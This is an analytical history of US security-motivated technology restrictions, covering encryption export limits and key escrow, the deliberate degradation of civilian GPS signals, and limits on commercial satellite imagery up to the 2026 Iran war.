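### The case for escrow and export limits

The government's best argument was about what most people, including criminals, would do. According to *The Encryption Debate* (Best, 1998), a report to Congress on the intelligence side of the dispute, US police carried out about 1,200 court-ordered criminal wiretaps a year, and investigators had encountered encryption in at least 500 cases over a few years. The number of such cases was growing by an estimated 50 to 100 per cent a year. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told Congress that unbreakable encryption would "ultimately devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism".

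Officials believed that escrow could keep encryption from defeating wiretaps without leaving the public exposed. It offered people a cipher much stronger than DES, and police would still need a court's permission to listen. Officials conceded that a determined criminal could find other encryption, but noted that criminals had kept using ordinary telephones through decades of wiretapping because telephones were convenient. Even a gang with its own encryption would have to deal with banks and airlines, and if those companies used escrowed products, police could follow at least some of what the gang did. William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, added that businesses would want spare keys in case they lost the originals, and that few would trust encryption they had downloaded from the internet.

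Good evidence supported the part about convenience. The National Research Council found that export limits had noticeably slowed the use of encryption abroad, although general indifference to security probably slowed it too. Americans made the most popular software, and very few foreign companies built encryption into comparable products. Major powers used their own ciphers, which US export limits could not affect.

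Officials also made an intelligence case, though less prominently. In 1997 Crowell told the House National Security Committee that lifting export controls immediately would make signals intelligence "much more difficult" and complicate collecting information on military targets. The committee agreed, and warned that unrestricted exports could reduce the technological advantage of US combat forces. Best concluded that signals intelligence was a significant factor in the debate but that secrecy prevented a full public analysis. The National Research Council, however, had judged in 1996 that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without classified information. It recommended relaxing export controls gradually but keeping some, and not promoting escrow aggressively while it was unproven.

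### What officials wrote in private

The internal papers show both motives. In April 1993 Ray Pollari, a Pentagon official, wrote in a memo that the national security community especially wanted to prevent good encryption from spreading overseas. "Actually, it is too late," Pollari added, because anyone with a modem could download DES, and someone had recently found a copy in just over three minutes. Three days later the Pentagon prepared a similar memo for the deputy secretary of defense. In it, the Pentagon left out Pollari's remark and instead warned that the spread of encryption would make signals intelligence more expensive or less productive, and noted that few people yet used the encryption available to them.

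Both memos also described how the president wanted to present Clipper. Officials were not to conceal from the public that law enforcement would have access to the keys. "National security officials are not mentioned," both memos added. The activist John Gilmore, who published the memos in *Some FOIA results re Clipper* (1993), took this to mean that the government had deliberately withheld the national security community's role. The sentence may instead have only described what the president's instruction covered. Either way, the Pentagon knew that the public description left out one group with an interest in the keys.

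The conflict was clearer over whether escrow would remain voluntary, as the administration often promised. In February 1993, two months before the announcement, a working group from the FBI, the NSA and the Justice Department finished *Encryption* (1993), an FBI briefing for the White House. The group concluded that technical solutions would work only if every encryption product contained them, so a law requiring government-approved encryption was necessary. EPIC published the briefing in August 1995 as evidence against the promise. The Clinton administration never adopted a domestic mandate as policy. When Freeh openly asked Congress for one in September 1997, Vice President Al Gore described the request as the FBI's own view.

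The briefing proves that the agencies promoting a voluntary system thought it would fail unless it became compulsory. It reveals less about the NSA's interest in Clipper, because the NSA had many passages blacked out before release.

### Why the policy ended

The administration retreated in stages. In July 1994 it agreed to work with industry on a system in which private organisations would hold the keys. By 1996 it was calling the system "key recovery" and presenting it as a way to help people who lost their keys. At the end of that year President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery within two years, but they had to renew their licences every six months so that the government could check their progress. In September 1998 the government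 dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products.

The rules of 14 January 2000 largely ended the dispute. After a technical review, companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to non-government customers everywhere except in seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The rules also lifted the restrictions on source code that anyone could obtain without paying a royalty. Sales to foreign governments still required a licence, though that July the administration exempted sales to the governments of the European Union and eight other countries. The remaining controls matched the two purposes that the National Research Council had described, since officials could still inspect new products and slow sales to many of the governments whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

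One reason for the change was foreign competition. A 1997 survey found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a university study in June 1999 found more than 800 from 35. These totals exaggerate the competition. The National Research Council looked at brochures and manuals for several foreign products and found serious weaknesses. One British program, for example, accepted keys one character long. But the 1999 study also counted at least 167 foreign products with strong encryption. American companies had also found legal ways around the rules. The owner of PGP, a well-known American encryption program, published the program's specifications in a book, which it could export freely, and a Swiss company used the book to write its own version.

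American companies used the foreign products to make an economic argument. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven participants in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign markets was the decisive reason escrow failed. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired Clinton's inter-agency committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who had run export administration at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that escrow could not work if companies refused to build it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, thought companies might have made escrow acceptable abroad by leaving each country's keys with its own courts, but nobody relied on the NSA for advice about markets. In late 1997 the European Commission rejected escrow, which made a common international system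 unlikely.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and told Jarvis and Martin that court rulings had been the main cause. The most important case concerned Snuffle, a program by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The rules allowed people to export hash functions, which detect changes in data, but not encryption. Bernstein wrote Snuffle, which turned a hash function into encryption, to show how arbitrary this distinction was. He sued the State Department in 1995, after trying for several years to get permission to export the code. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing system unconstitutionally restrained it. After the Commerce Department took over, she ruled against its regulations too, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision on 6 May 1999.

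Other judges disagreed. Philip Karn wanted to export a diskette containing code from a cryptography book that had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas. The State Department refused permission, and a judge in Washington dismissed his challenge.

Jarvis and Martin say the courts played a small role, partly because McConnell did not remember the cases coming up in policy discussions and partly because the litigation was unfinished when, by their account, escrow ended in late 1997. The Congressional Research Service, however, says the administration kept using export licences to promote key recovery until September 1999, four months after the appeals court's ruling. The timing does not prove that the ruling caused the change, but the courts may have mattered more than Jarvis and Martin suggest. Their sample was also small, and former officials may remember their own roles too favourably.

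*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls Blaze's discovery the "final death blow" to Clipper, but none of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed considered it decisive. The two accounts are compatible if the flaw helped to end the chip and industry ended the policy, which lasted at least three more years. The chip already had little market to lose, since AT&T was the only company that ever built a full product around it.

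### After decontrol

The NSA's fears did not come true quickly. According to the national security publication The Cipher Brief, the loss of intelligence after decontrol was "minimal" because encryption was expensive, inconvenient and slow, and very few people used it. The spread of the internet instead gave intelligence agencies a "golden age". The National Research Council had also found that people were indifferent to security, though the article gives no figures. The NSA had also turned to weakening encryption covertly, so its later success does not show how it would have fared otherwise. Baker still thinks the agency was right and told Jarvis and Martin that criminals and terrorists were only beginning to benefit from unbreakable encryption in mass-market products. That view is easier to defend for the years after phones and messaging apps began to encrypt by default.

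The export limits continued to weaken web security after they ended. In the 1990s engineers had built weak "export-grade" options into the software that protects web connections, and many websites still supported them in 2015. That March, researchers from INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed an attack they called FREAK. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website changed the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The website replied with a 512-bit key, and faulty browsers accepted it although they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could work out the matching private key in several hours, with about $100 of rented computing, and then read or alter the traffic. About a third of websites with trusted certificates were initially vulnerable. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

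A second attack, Logjam, followed in May. It exploited a flaw in the web's security protocol itself to force connections down to the 512-bit version of Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. Because many servers used the same few 512-bit numbers, an attacker could do most of the calculation once, in about a week, and then break individual connections in about a minute. Around 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. By then the 40-bit and 512-bit limits had been obsolete for fifteen years, and the people at risk included Americans, whom the rules had never officially covered.

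### The two policies under the five tests

The government had mixed motives for the export limits. The NSA, which stood to gain intelligence from them, reviewed licences and led on policy. The exemptions covered banks and American companies abroad but left most foreign users with encryption that an intelligence agency could read. Officials acknowledged the intelligence purpose to the National Research Council and to Congress, and their private papers show the same purpose. The timing also suggests an intelligence motive. The 40-bit limit stayed in place for more than a year after Doligez showed that it no longer protected users, and officials first raised it in exchange for a promise of access to keys. The rules of 2000 suggest that the government could have adopted narrower limits earlier, aimed at foreign governments and a few hostile states. Crime was a weak reason for the limits, since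 a drug trafficker in Miami could legally buy the strongest encryption on sale.

Key escrow came closer to a concealed-motive control. The Justice Department had asked for Clipper, and the FBI's concern about wiretaps was sincere, although Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised the bureau, later said that encryption had not been causing it much trouble. Officials promised that the system would be voluntary while their own experts advised that it had to be compulsory. They also left intelligence agencies out of the public description, although Froomkin could read in the rules that those agencies might request keys. On the present evidence, escrow was therefore a mixed-motive control, but the passages that the NSA blacked out of the February 1993 briefing before its release could change that conclusion.

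## Degraded civilian GPS signals, 1978 to 2007

The US government was much more open about why it degraded the Global Positioning System (GPS) than about why it promoted key escrow. GPS is a military satellite system that anyone with a receiver can use for free. From March 1990 to May 2000, apart from breaks for two military operations, the Department of Defense added an error to the civilian signals, a practice it called Selective Availability, so that enemies could not use them to aim weapons accurately. American forces had receivers that removed the error, though at first they had far too few.

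### How GPS finds a position

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 kilometres above the Earth and constantly broadcast coded radio signals, along with the time and data about their own orbits. Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995), in *The Global Positioning System*, a study that the research organisation RAND carried out for the White House, explain how a receiver turns these signals into a position:

1. The receiver generates the same code as the satellite and shifts its own copy in time until the two match. The size of the shift shows how long the signal took to arrive.
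2. It multiplies that time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from directly overhead takes about 0.07 seconds.
3. With the distances to three satellites whose positions it knows, the receiver could in theory work out where it is.
4. In practice its clock does not agree exactly with the satellites' atomic clocks, which adds the same error to every distance. A fourth satellite gives the receiver enough information to calculate that error and remove it.

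Selective Availability made civilian GPS less accurate by slightly varying the satellites' clocks and falsifying their orbit data. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 200 billionths of a second makes the measured distance to a satellite wrong by 60 metres. The false orbit data made receivers measure from the wrong starting points. According to the government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, written when the policy ended, the error kept changing in a way that stopped users from quickly averaging it out. The changes followed a code, so a receiver with the right cryptographic key could reverse them.

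The Defense Department promised that a civilian receiver would be within 100 metres of its horizontal position 95 per cent of the time. Military receivers were supposed to be within about 21 metres. Without the deliberate error added by Selective Availability, civilians could expect about 30 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). Recent measurements had shown errors of only 5 to 10 metres, so the deliberate error was far larger than all the natural ones together.

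### Civilian access and the 1983 shootdown

The Air Force launched the first developmental GPS satellite in February 1978. The system's designers expected civilians to use it because they had seen civilians adopt Transit, an earlier navigation system for the Navy's missile submarines. The Navy had coded Transit's signals to keep others out but released the codes in 1967 under civilian pressure. By 1983, only 800 of Transit's nearly 39,000 users were military. GPS satellites instead broadcast one code for civilians and a more precise one for the armed forces.

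In April 1981 the Secretary of Defense announced in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette, that civilians would get the best accuracy possible "within the limits of national security considerations". The Defense Department expected this to be 200 metres, meaning that half of all positions would be off by more than that, and would review the figure every year. McLaughlin (1997), in *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*, a paper for the Air Force's staff college, cites the notice as proof that the department had by then decided both to give civilians access and to limit its accuracy.

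Nobody had expected civilian receivers to do better than 100 metres, but during the 1980s they reached about 20, according to *Selective Availability a bad memory for GPS developers and users*, an article by Spirent, a maker of navigation test equipment. Spirent gives this as the reason for Selective Availability. The unexpected accuracy may explain why the department thought it urgent to degrade the signal, but the intention to limit civilian accuracy was older.

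On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it was operational, which it expected in 1988. Many accounts date civilian GPS from this offer. Given the 1981 notice, the degraded signal cannot have been the Pentagon's response to the offer, although *Global Positioning System Selective Availability* (McGee, 1999), a study by an army major, describes it that way. McLaughlin calls the offer a "done deal" that President Reagan used to score points against the Soviet Union.

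The offer still mattered, because a president's public promise is harder to withdraw than a notice that the Pentagon could revise each year. In 1991 the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the offer, promising the world's aviation authorities at least ten years of free service from 1993. Safety was a reason given for letting civilians use GPS, but nobody gave it as the reason for degrading their signal.

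### Activation and the Gulf War

The Pentagon could not fully apply Selective Availability until it had second-generation satellites, which it began launching in February 1989. It first switched on the error on 25 March 1990. A little over four months later, Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the United States began sending troops to a desert with few roads or landmarks.

The troops badly needed GPS, but the armed forces owned few military receivers. The Pentagon hurriedly bought about 10,000 civilian receivers from Trimble Navigation and 3,000 from Magellan Systems, and soldiers taped some of them to vehicles and helicopter instrument panels. The government had exempted military receivers from the deliberate error, but close to 90 per cent of the GPS receivers in the war were commercial models, which could not remove it.

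The government therefore set the error to zero, in August 1990 according to Pace and colleagues' chronology and in September according to the official talking points. Another reason, according to Pace and colleagues, was that the unfinished set of satellites gave only limited three-dimensional coverage. The government restored the error on 1 July 1991 and switched it off again in 1994, when US forces entered Haiti with commercial receivers.

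McLaughlin asks why the government turned off Selective Availability in two conflicts, when American troops were most likely to need it, if it was essential to their protection. He answers that officials thought neither opponent could use GPS against US forces. That makes both decisions reasonable, but it means no immediate threat justified degrading the signal in peacetime. The peacetime policy was aimed at future enemies. Defence officials hoped that an unreliable signal would discourage foreign armies from building weapons around GPS. They also feared that if civilians got used to the accurate signal, any president would find it hard to take it away in a crisis.

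### How differential correction removed the error

By then, civilians already had a way around the restriction. In the 1980s surveyors had begun to use differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known location measures the error in the signals and passes the correction to others nearby. They did so at first to cope with the small number of satellites, but the method also cancelled Selective Availability. A simplified example, which assumes that both receivers have already corrected their own clocks, shows why:

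1. A station stands on a precisely surveyed point, so it can calculate how far away each satellite should be. For one satellite the answer is 21,000,000 metres.
2. Selective Availability has made that satellite's clock 200 billionths of a second slow. The station measures a distance of 21,000,060 metres.
3. The station broadcasts a message by radio: subtract 60 metres from the distance to this satellite.
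4. A ship nearby measures its own distance to the same satellite as 21,004,063 metres. It subtracts 60 and gets 21,004,003. The true figure is 21,004,000, so an error of 63 metres has become an error of three.
5. The ship corrects its distances to the other satellites in the same way and then calculates its position.

A differential GPS station only has to measure the total error, so it does not need a military key or any knowledge of how the Pentagon varies the satellites' clocks. The National Research Council pointed out that a larger deliberate error would therefore have made little difference. The correction also removes natural errors, such as atmospheric delays, so a civilian with differential GPS could determine a position to within 1 to 7 metres, more accurately than a soldier with a standard military receiver. The method works less well far from the station, where a ship may be using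 different satellites or receiving their signals through a different part of the atmosphere.

Private companies sold such corrections. John E. Chance and Associates, for example, sent them by satellite from ten American stations and advertised an accuracy of about 40 centimetres for a moving receiver. But the largest projects belonged to the government. A ship entering a harbour needs to know its position to within 8 to 20 metres, and the degraded civilian signal could be off by 100 metres. The Coast Guard built a chain of radio beacons to broadcast free corrections in harbours and their approaches. The beacons were designed to give an accuracy better than 10 metres, and prototypes came close to one metre. The Transportation Department declared them operational in January 1996.

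The FAA wanted something similar for aircraft. Its Wide Area Augmentation System would combine measurements from 24 ground stations and broadcast corrections from satellites across the country, at an estimated cost of $400 million to $500 million. Besides correcting for Selective Availability, both agencies wanted to warn users quickly when a satellite failed, and pilots landing in bad weather needed more accuracy than even an undegraded signal could give. But the deliberate error made the FAA's system more complex and expensive. The FAA was paying to remove an error that another part of the government was paying to add, and the safety argument supported the FAA.

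McLaughlin saw some sense in this because free official corrections would discourage private and foreign services, and the United States could turn off its own stations in an emergency. The Pentagon planned to shut down any station under American control if the president invoked wartime powers, and to destroy or deceive hostile stations in a combat zone.

Beacons in neutral countries were harder to deal with. Pace and colleagues simulated beacons in Northeast Asia and found that 13 could cover large areas, especially at night, when the upper atmosphere reflects their signals over long distances. An army could use a neutral neighbour's beacons. Attacking them might widen the war, and many would also be guiding civilian ships or aircraft.

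### How much protection the error gave

The Defense Department told the National Research Council that Selective Availability gave US forces a clear strategic and tactical advantage. It acknowledged that differential GPS existed but argued that enemies were more likely to use the uncorrected civilian signal because it took less effort and skill. The council's committee disagreed, reasoning that anyone able to build a GPS-guided weapon could also use differential corrections. Russia's GLONASS navigation satellites already broadcast an open signal about as accurate as undegraded GPS.

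Pace and colleagues found that the error could protect a small, hardened target from a cruise missile with a conventional warhead, though this mattered only if the attacker knew the target's position to within a few metres. The error did little to protect ports, warehouses and airfields, which are large enough to hit with the degraded signal. Missiles with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads could miss by hundreds of metres and still be effective. GPS could improve the accuracy of a Scud ballistic missile by only 20 to 25 per cent, and most of that gain was available with the error on.

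These calculations suggest that Selective Availability gave real but narrow protection, which would last only until an enemy obtained differential GPS equipment. Pace and colleagues thought hostile weapons using differential corrections could appear within 12 to 18 months.

The two studies nevertheless gave different advice. The National Research Council wanted the government to set the error to zero at once and, after three years, give up the option of restoring it. Pace and colleagues found no compelling military or economic reason either to keep the error on in peacetime or to turn it off. They recommended waiting to turn it off until the United States had consulted its allies and demonstrated another way to deny GPS to an enemy. Similarly, a 1995 Senate bill would have ended Selective Availability by May 1996 unless the Pentagon produced a plan to deny GPS to hostile forces without hindering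 civilian or U.S. military users.

### Denying GPS in one region

The alternative was to jam GPS where the fighting was. GPS signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground, so a small jammer is enough. At a conference in 1994, David Lewis, a director at the electronics company Magnavox, displayed two home-made jammers not much bigger than a cigarette packet. He claimed they could block every civilian receiver within ten miles with a tenth of a watt.

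The armed forces could jam the civilian signal over a battlefield and still navigate with their encrypted signal, which the satellites also broadcast on a second frequency. An enemy's differential station would then be useless because it would have no signal to correct. The forces could jam GLONASS as well. Receivers outside the jammed area would work normally, whereas Selective Availability had degraded the civilian signal worldwide to hinder adversaries. Civilians inside the area, however, would lose satellite navigation completely instead of receiving a degraded signal.

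Jamming the civilian signal could also cut American troops off from the encrypted one, because most military receivers used the civilian signal to lock on to it. The troops needed receivers that could find the encrypted signal directly. The National Research Council said the technology was available and the military could train for jamming in less than three years. The Pentagon also had to replace the thousands of civilian receivers it had bought for the Gulf War.

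### Why the policy ended

President Clinton announced in March 1996 that he intended to end Selective Availability (SA) within a decade. According to *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996), the White House's summary of his directive, the timing would allow the armed forces "to prepare fully for operations without SA". The Pentagon was to develop ways to prevent hostile use of GPS and preserve a US military advantage without unduly disrupting civilian use. From 2000, the president would decide each year whether to keep SA, advised by officials including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence.

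Clinton ended the degradation at the first of these reviews, six years before his own deadline. In the White House's *Statement by the President Regarding the United States' Decision to Stop Degrading* (2000), he promised that civilians could locate themselves up to ten times more accurately from midnight on 1 May. In the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000), an assistant secretary of defense and civilian officials explained the decision to reporters. Existing receivers became more accurate overnight without modification.

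Officials mostly talked about commerce. *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000), a fact sheet issued that day, put the number of users at more than four million and predicted that an $8 billion market would double in three years. A car's navigation system would be able to distinguish between two parallel highways. But the market had grown from $85 million a year in 1990 while the error was in force. Pace and colleagues had found that falling prices increased sales much more than accuracy did, and companies that sold differential corrections benefited from the restriction. Commercial pressure gave Clinton a good reason to end the policy, but it does not explain why he waited four years after announcing that he would.

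Rival systems probably had less influence on the decision. GLONASS had weakened the military case for degrading the signal, and the National Research Council hoped that ending the deliberate error would reassure foreign governments and perhaps forestall new competitors. McGee noted that some countries were reluctant to depend on a system that the US military controlled and deliberately made less accurate. If preventing competition was a serious aim, it failed, since Europe and China later built their own navigation systems.

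The military's new ability to jam GPS regionally best explains when the government ended the error. Pace and colleagues had made such an alternative a condition for ending it, Clinton had told the Pentagon to develop one, and the fact sheet announced that the military had now demonstrated it. But this evidence comes from a government that wanted to show that the decision would not harm national security, and the first review was due in 2000 whether or not the jammers worked. The explanation still makes sense, because differential GPS had already removed most of the error's military value, and once the Pentagon had a substitute, it had little reason to resist companies and civilian agencies that wanted the better signal.

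The government said it never intended to use Selective Availability again, and repeated this after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until 2007, foreign users had to rely on this assurance, because new satellites could still add the error. On 18 September that year, the government decided to buy the next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*. The armed forces kept their encrypted signal, so they could still navigate in places where they had jammed everyone else's signals.

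### A military control without a safety pretext

Selective Availability was an openly military control, and the public record does not support calling it a safety pretext. The 1981 notice cited national security nine years before the Pentagon switched the error on. Defence officials told the National Research Council that they wanted to keep an advantage over potential enemies, and Clinton's 1996 policy used the words "military advantage". Protecting people from guided weapons is a kind of safety, but officials did not present the error as a measure against crime or accidents.

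The tests for a hidden motive also suggest that the restriction was an openly military measure. The Pentagon asked for it, ran the satellites and exempted its own forces and selected allies, as an agency with its own interests might, but it did so in public. It removed the error when American soldiers needed accurate civilian receivers and restored it after the war, as one would expect of a military tool. Safety was used misleadingly only in the 1983 offer, when the White House presented civilian access as a response to a disaster although the Pentagon had already planned it.

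Intelligence agencies briefed the National Research Council on threats in secret, so outsiders could not check some of the evidence. But the purpose of the deliberate GPS error was public, so engineers could ask whether the error achieved it. By 1995, two expert studies had worked out which weapons the error would stop and how an enemy could get around it. Critics of the 56-bit encryption key could not assess that standard in the same way while it was new.

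## Limits on commercial satellite images, 1978 to 2026

Governments have limited satellite images because enemies can use them to find targets, which is much the same reason the Pentagon degraded civilian GPS. But the images also let outsiders check a government's claims about its own wars. The United States at first limited how much detail civilian satellites could record. As foreign companies began to sell equally sharp images, it relied more on buying up images or asking American companies to withhold them.

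### Why resolution mattered

The resolution of a satellite image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Halving that width puts four times as many pixels on every object. A car of about 8 square metres fills less than a tenth of a pixel at 10 metres, two pixels at 2 metres and 50 at 0.4 metres. An analyst can find an airfield in a 10-metre image, but a fighter jet parked there covers only a pixel or two. In a 1-metre image, the analyst can count the jets. The image's age also matters, since a month-old image still shows where a building is but not where a ship is now.

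By the late 1960s, American spy satellites could make out objects less than a metre across, and only the Soviet Union had anything comparable. Most countries could be watched from orbit but had no way to do the same. Sharp civilian images threatened this lead because anyone who could pay for them would be able to see American deployments. Foreign armies could also learn from the images what a satellite can see, and therefore what they needed to hide.

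### From a secret limit to licences

In 1978 the Carter administration used a classified directive to limit American civilian satellites to a resolution no finer than 10 metres. Scientists lost little at first, because NASA's Landsat images had pixels about 80 metres wide. But France began selling 10-metre images from its SPOT satellite in 1986, and the Soviet Union offered 5-metre ones the next year. President Reagan dropped the limit in January 1988.

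The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 made it easier for private companies to enter the satellite imaging business. Each needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department. According to *Blind Spots* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), the licences let the government order a company to withhold images for national security, a power known as shutter control. Such an order is hard to challenge as censorship because it goes to a satellite operator rather than a publisher.

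President Clinton's policy of March 1994 allowed companies to sell images as sharp as 1 metre, which officials hoped would help them lead the world market. In return, the government could suspend imaging or sales whenever they might compromise national security, international obligations or foreign policy. Companies also had to transmit their data in a form that the government could still use during a suspension, even when it cut off every other customer.

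### The limit on images of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman amendment, which Congress passed as part of the defence authorisation act for 1997, barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Regulators set the limit at a resolution of 2 metres and also applied it to the West Bank, Gaza and the Golan Heights. The amendment was openly intended to protect Israel, a US ally, and the US government's own satellites were exempt.

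The amendment tied the limit to what foreign companies sold, but regulators kept it at 2 metres for years after those companies began selling sharper images. A French satellite launched in December 2011 supplied half-metre images. In 2014 the US government let American companies sell quarter-metre images of most of the world, which contain 64 times as many pixels as 2-metre images of the same area. Archaeologists at Oxford, among others, complained that the 2-metre limit prevented them from monitoring damage to ancient sites in the Palestinian territories. The government relaxed the limit to 0.4 metres only in 2020.

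### The 2020 licensing reform

The same year, the Commerce Department applied the idea of foreign supply to the whole industry. Its new rules sorted satellites into three tiers by asking who else sold similar images:

- If foreign companies did, the government gave up its power to order a temporary halt under the licence.
- If only other American companies did, it kept that power.
- If nobody did, it could also add temporary conditions to the licence, such as a limit on detail.

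The reform, as quoted by CJR, also required restrictions to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". The rules reflected the fact that restricting an American company achieves little when a foreign one will sell the same picture. Officials could still ask a company to withhold images, or pay it to do so.

### Buying the view of Afghanistan

The Pentagon had already paid for such a restriction in October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan. Ikonos, owned by the American company Space Imaging, was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution, recording details about a metre across. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to Ikonos images of the war zone for about $1.9 million for the first month. It renewed the deal once and let it lapse in December.

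News organisations and aid groups could not buy new Ikonos images of Afghanistan while the Pentagon's exclusive contract lasted, just as if the government had ordered a halt to sales. But officials did not have to declare a threat to national security, and there was no order for a newspaper to challenge in court. The Pentagon could also show these unclassified images to allies more easily than images from spy satellites, which explains why it wanted them but not why it needed to be the only customer.

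Buying all the images worked because only one company sold them. By 2026, Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, had more than 200 satellites, could photograph most of the Earth's land every day, and had competitors in several countries.

### Ukraine in 2025

In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified commercial satellite images that the US government had bought. The suspension was part of a pause in aid and intelligence that President Trump ordered after a public quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky. The pause was a bargaining tactic, which Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared to hitting a mule to get its attention. Access returned within days, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

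The United States controlled the supply of images that Ukraine depended on, and it was taking advantage of that dependence. No official claimed that the images endangered anyone. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor, formerly Maxar, afterward saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellite systems.

### The Iran war in 2026

The widest known restrictions followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Planet tightened its limits in three steps:

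1. On 6 March it delayed new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. Images of Iran itself were exempt, according to Al-Monitor (2026).
2. A few days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added Iran and nearby allied bases. In CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026), Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians.
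3. On 4 April it began to withhold images indefinitely, going back to 9 March. It told customers that the US government had asked all providers to do so "voluntarily", in an email that Michigan Public (2026) quotes. It would still release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

Vantor also limited who could buy images of areas where US and allied forces were operating. But it told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). This is hard to reconcile with Planet's statement that the request went to every provider. Vantor had restricted images of American bases for years, so officials may have had little to ask of Vantor.

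The request was probably less voluntary than it sounds. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Rudich, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that some operators earned as much as 59 per cent of their revenue from US defence and intelligence agencies. A company that depends on those agencies can see the risk of refusing even without a legal order. A request also avoids the 2020 rules on area and duration. Rudich also reports that blank areas appeared over Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti, South Sudan and an air base in California.

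In May Washington also asked the European Union to delay releasing images of part of the Gulf of Oman from two types of Copernicus satellite, whose images are free to everyone. On 13 July the Council of the EU's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) approved a 24-hour delay to stop states or armed groups from using the images against the interests of the Union or its allies. Two weeks later a one-sentence correction, the Council of the EU's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), declared the decision's publication void without giving a reason, so it is unclear whether the delay took effect.

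Planet lifted its block in early July after nearly four months, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) described access as only partly restored. By then, the House Intelligence Committee had asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government.

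### Did the limits protect troops?

The danger to troops was real. An Iranian drone killed six American service members at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait at the start of the war. Rudich reports that data from foreign satellites had helped Iran carry out deadly strikes on American bases. A recent picture can show an attacker where aircraft are parked or whether the last strike destroyed a radar. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that nobody wants adversaries to use commercial images for targeting.

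It is less clear that American companies were the source of the danger. By May, CJR had found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American vendor. Iran had its own satellite images, and several news outlets reported that it also received targeting data from Russia and images from China. In May, the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran. Militarnyi reported that Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places American companies had stopped showing.

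The limits still have some value despite foreign supply, because Planet photographed the region more often than most rivals could. An army under attack may reasonably want to deny its enemy even a small improvement in imagery. But Planet's images were probably of only modest benefit to a state with Russian and Chinese help.

Lair also thought that a two-week delay solved the targeting problem and doubted that an indefinite one added much. This argument is convincing for ships, aircraft and mobile launchers, which will usually have moved by then. It is weaker for fixed sites, because a damaged radar may still be out of action after two weeks, and Iran would benefit from knowing that. But a longer delay for bases alone would have met this concern without withholding images of the whole region.

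### What journalists, aid groups and researchers lost

Before the restrictions, commercial images had helped reporters challenge official accounts of the war. On the war's first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Trump denied that the United States was responsible. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) recounts that journalists used satellite images and videos to conclude that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school, and that a US military investigation later found the United States responsible.

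Delays make such work slower and less certain. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Planet's first delay, of 96 hours, was already longer than that.

The block also left reporters more dependent on images released by Iran. The *Washington Post* used them to study damage to American bases, and checked them against older Planet images and less detailed European ones. It counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than had been publicly acknowledged. Ten of the structures did not appear in Iran's images, and the reporters found them only by searching Planet's older images.

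Aid groups and researchers lost a way to study places they could not visit. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy organisation, said that people also use Planet's images to track refugees, find damage and monitor farming. The restrictions covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as areas with American troops, according to Militarnyi, and made it harder to investigate possible war crimes and assess civilians' needs.

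Some users found substitutes. Bellingcat, an investigative group, mapped damage with European radar images, and the magazine *New Lines* bought sharper pictures from Airbus, which charges a few hundred dollars per image. But these sources could not fully replace near-daily, high-resolution images, especially for finding unreported events.

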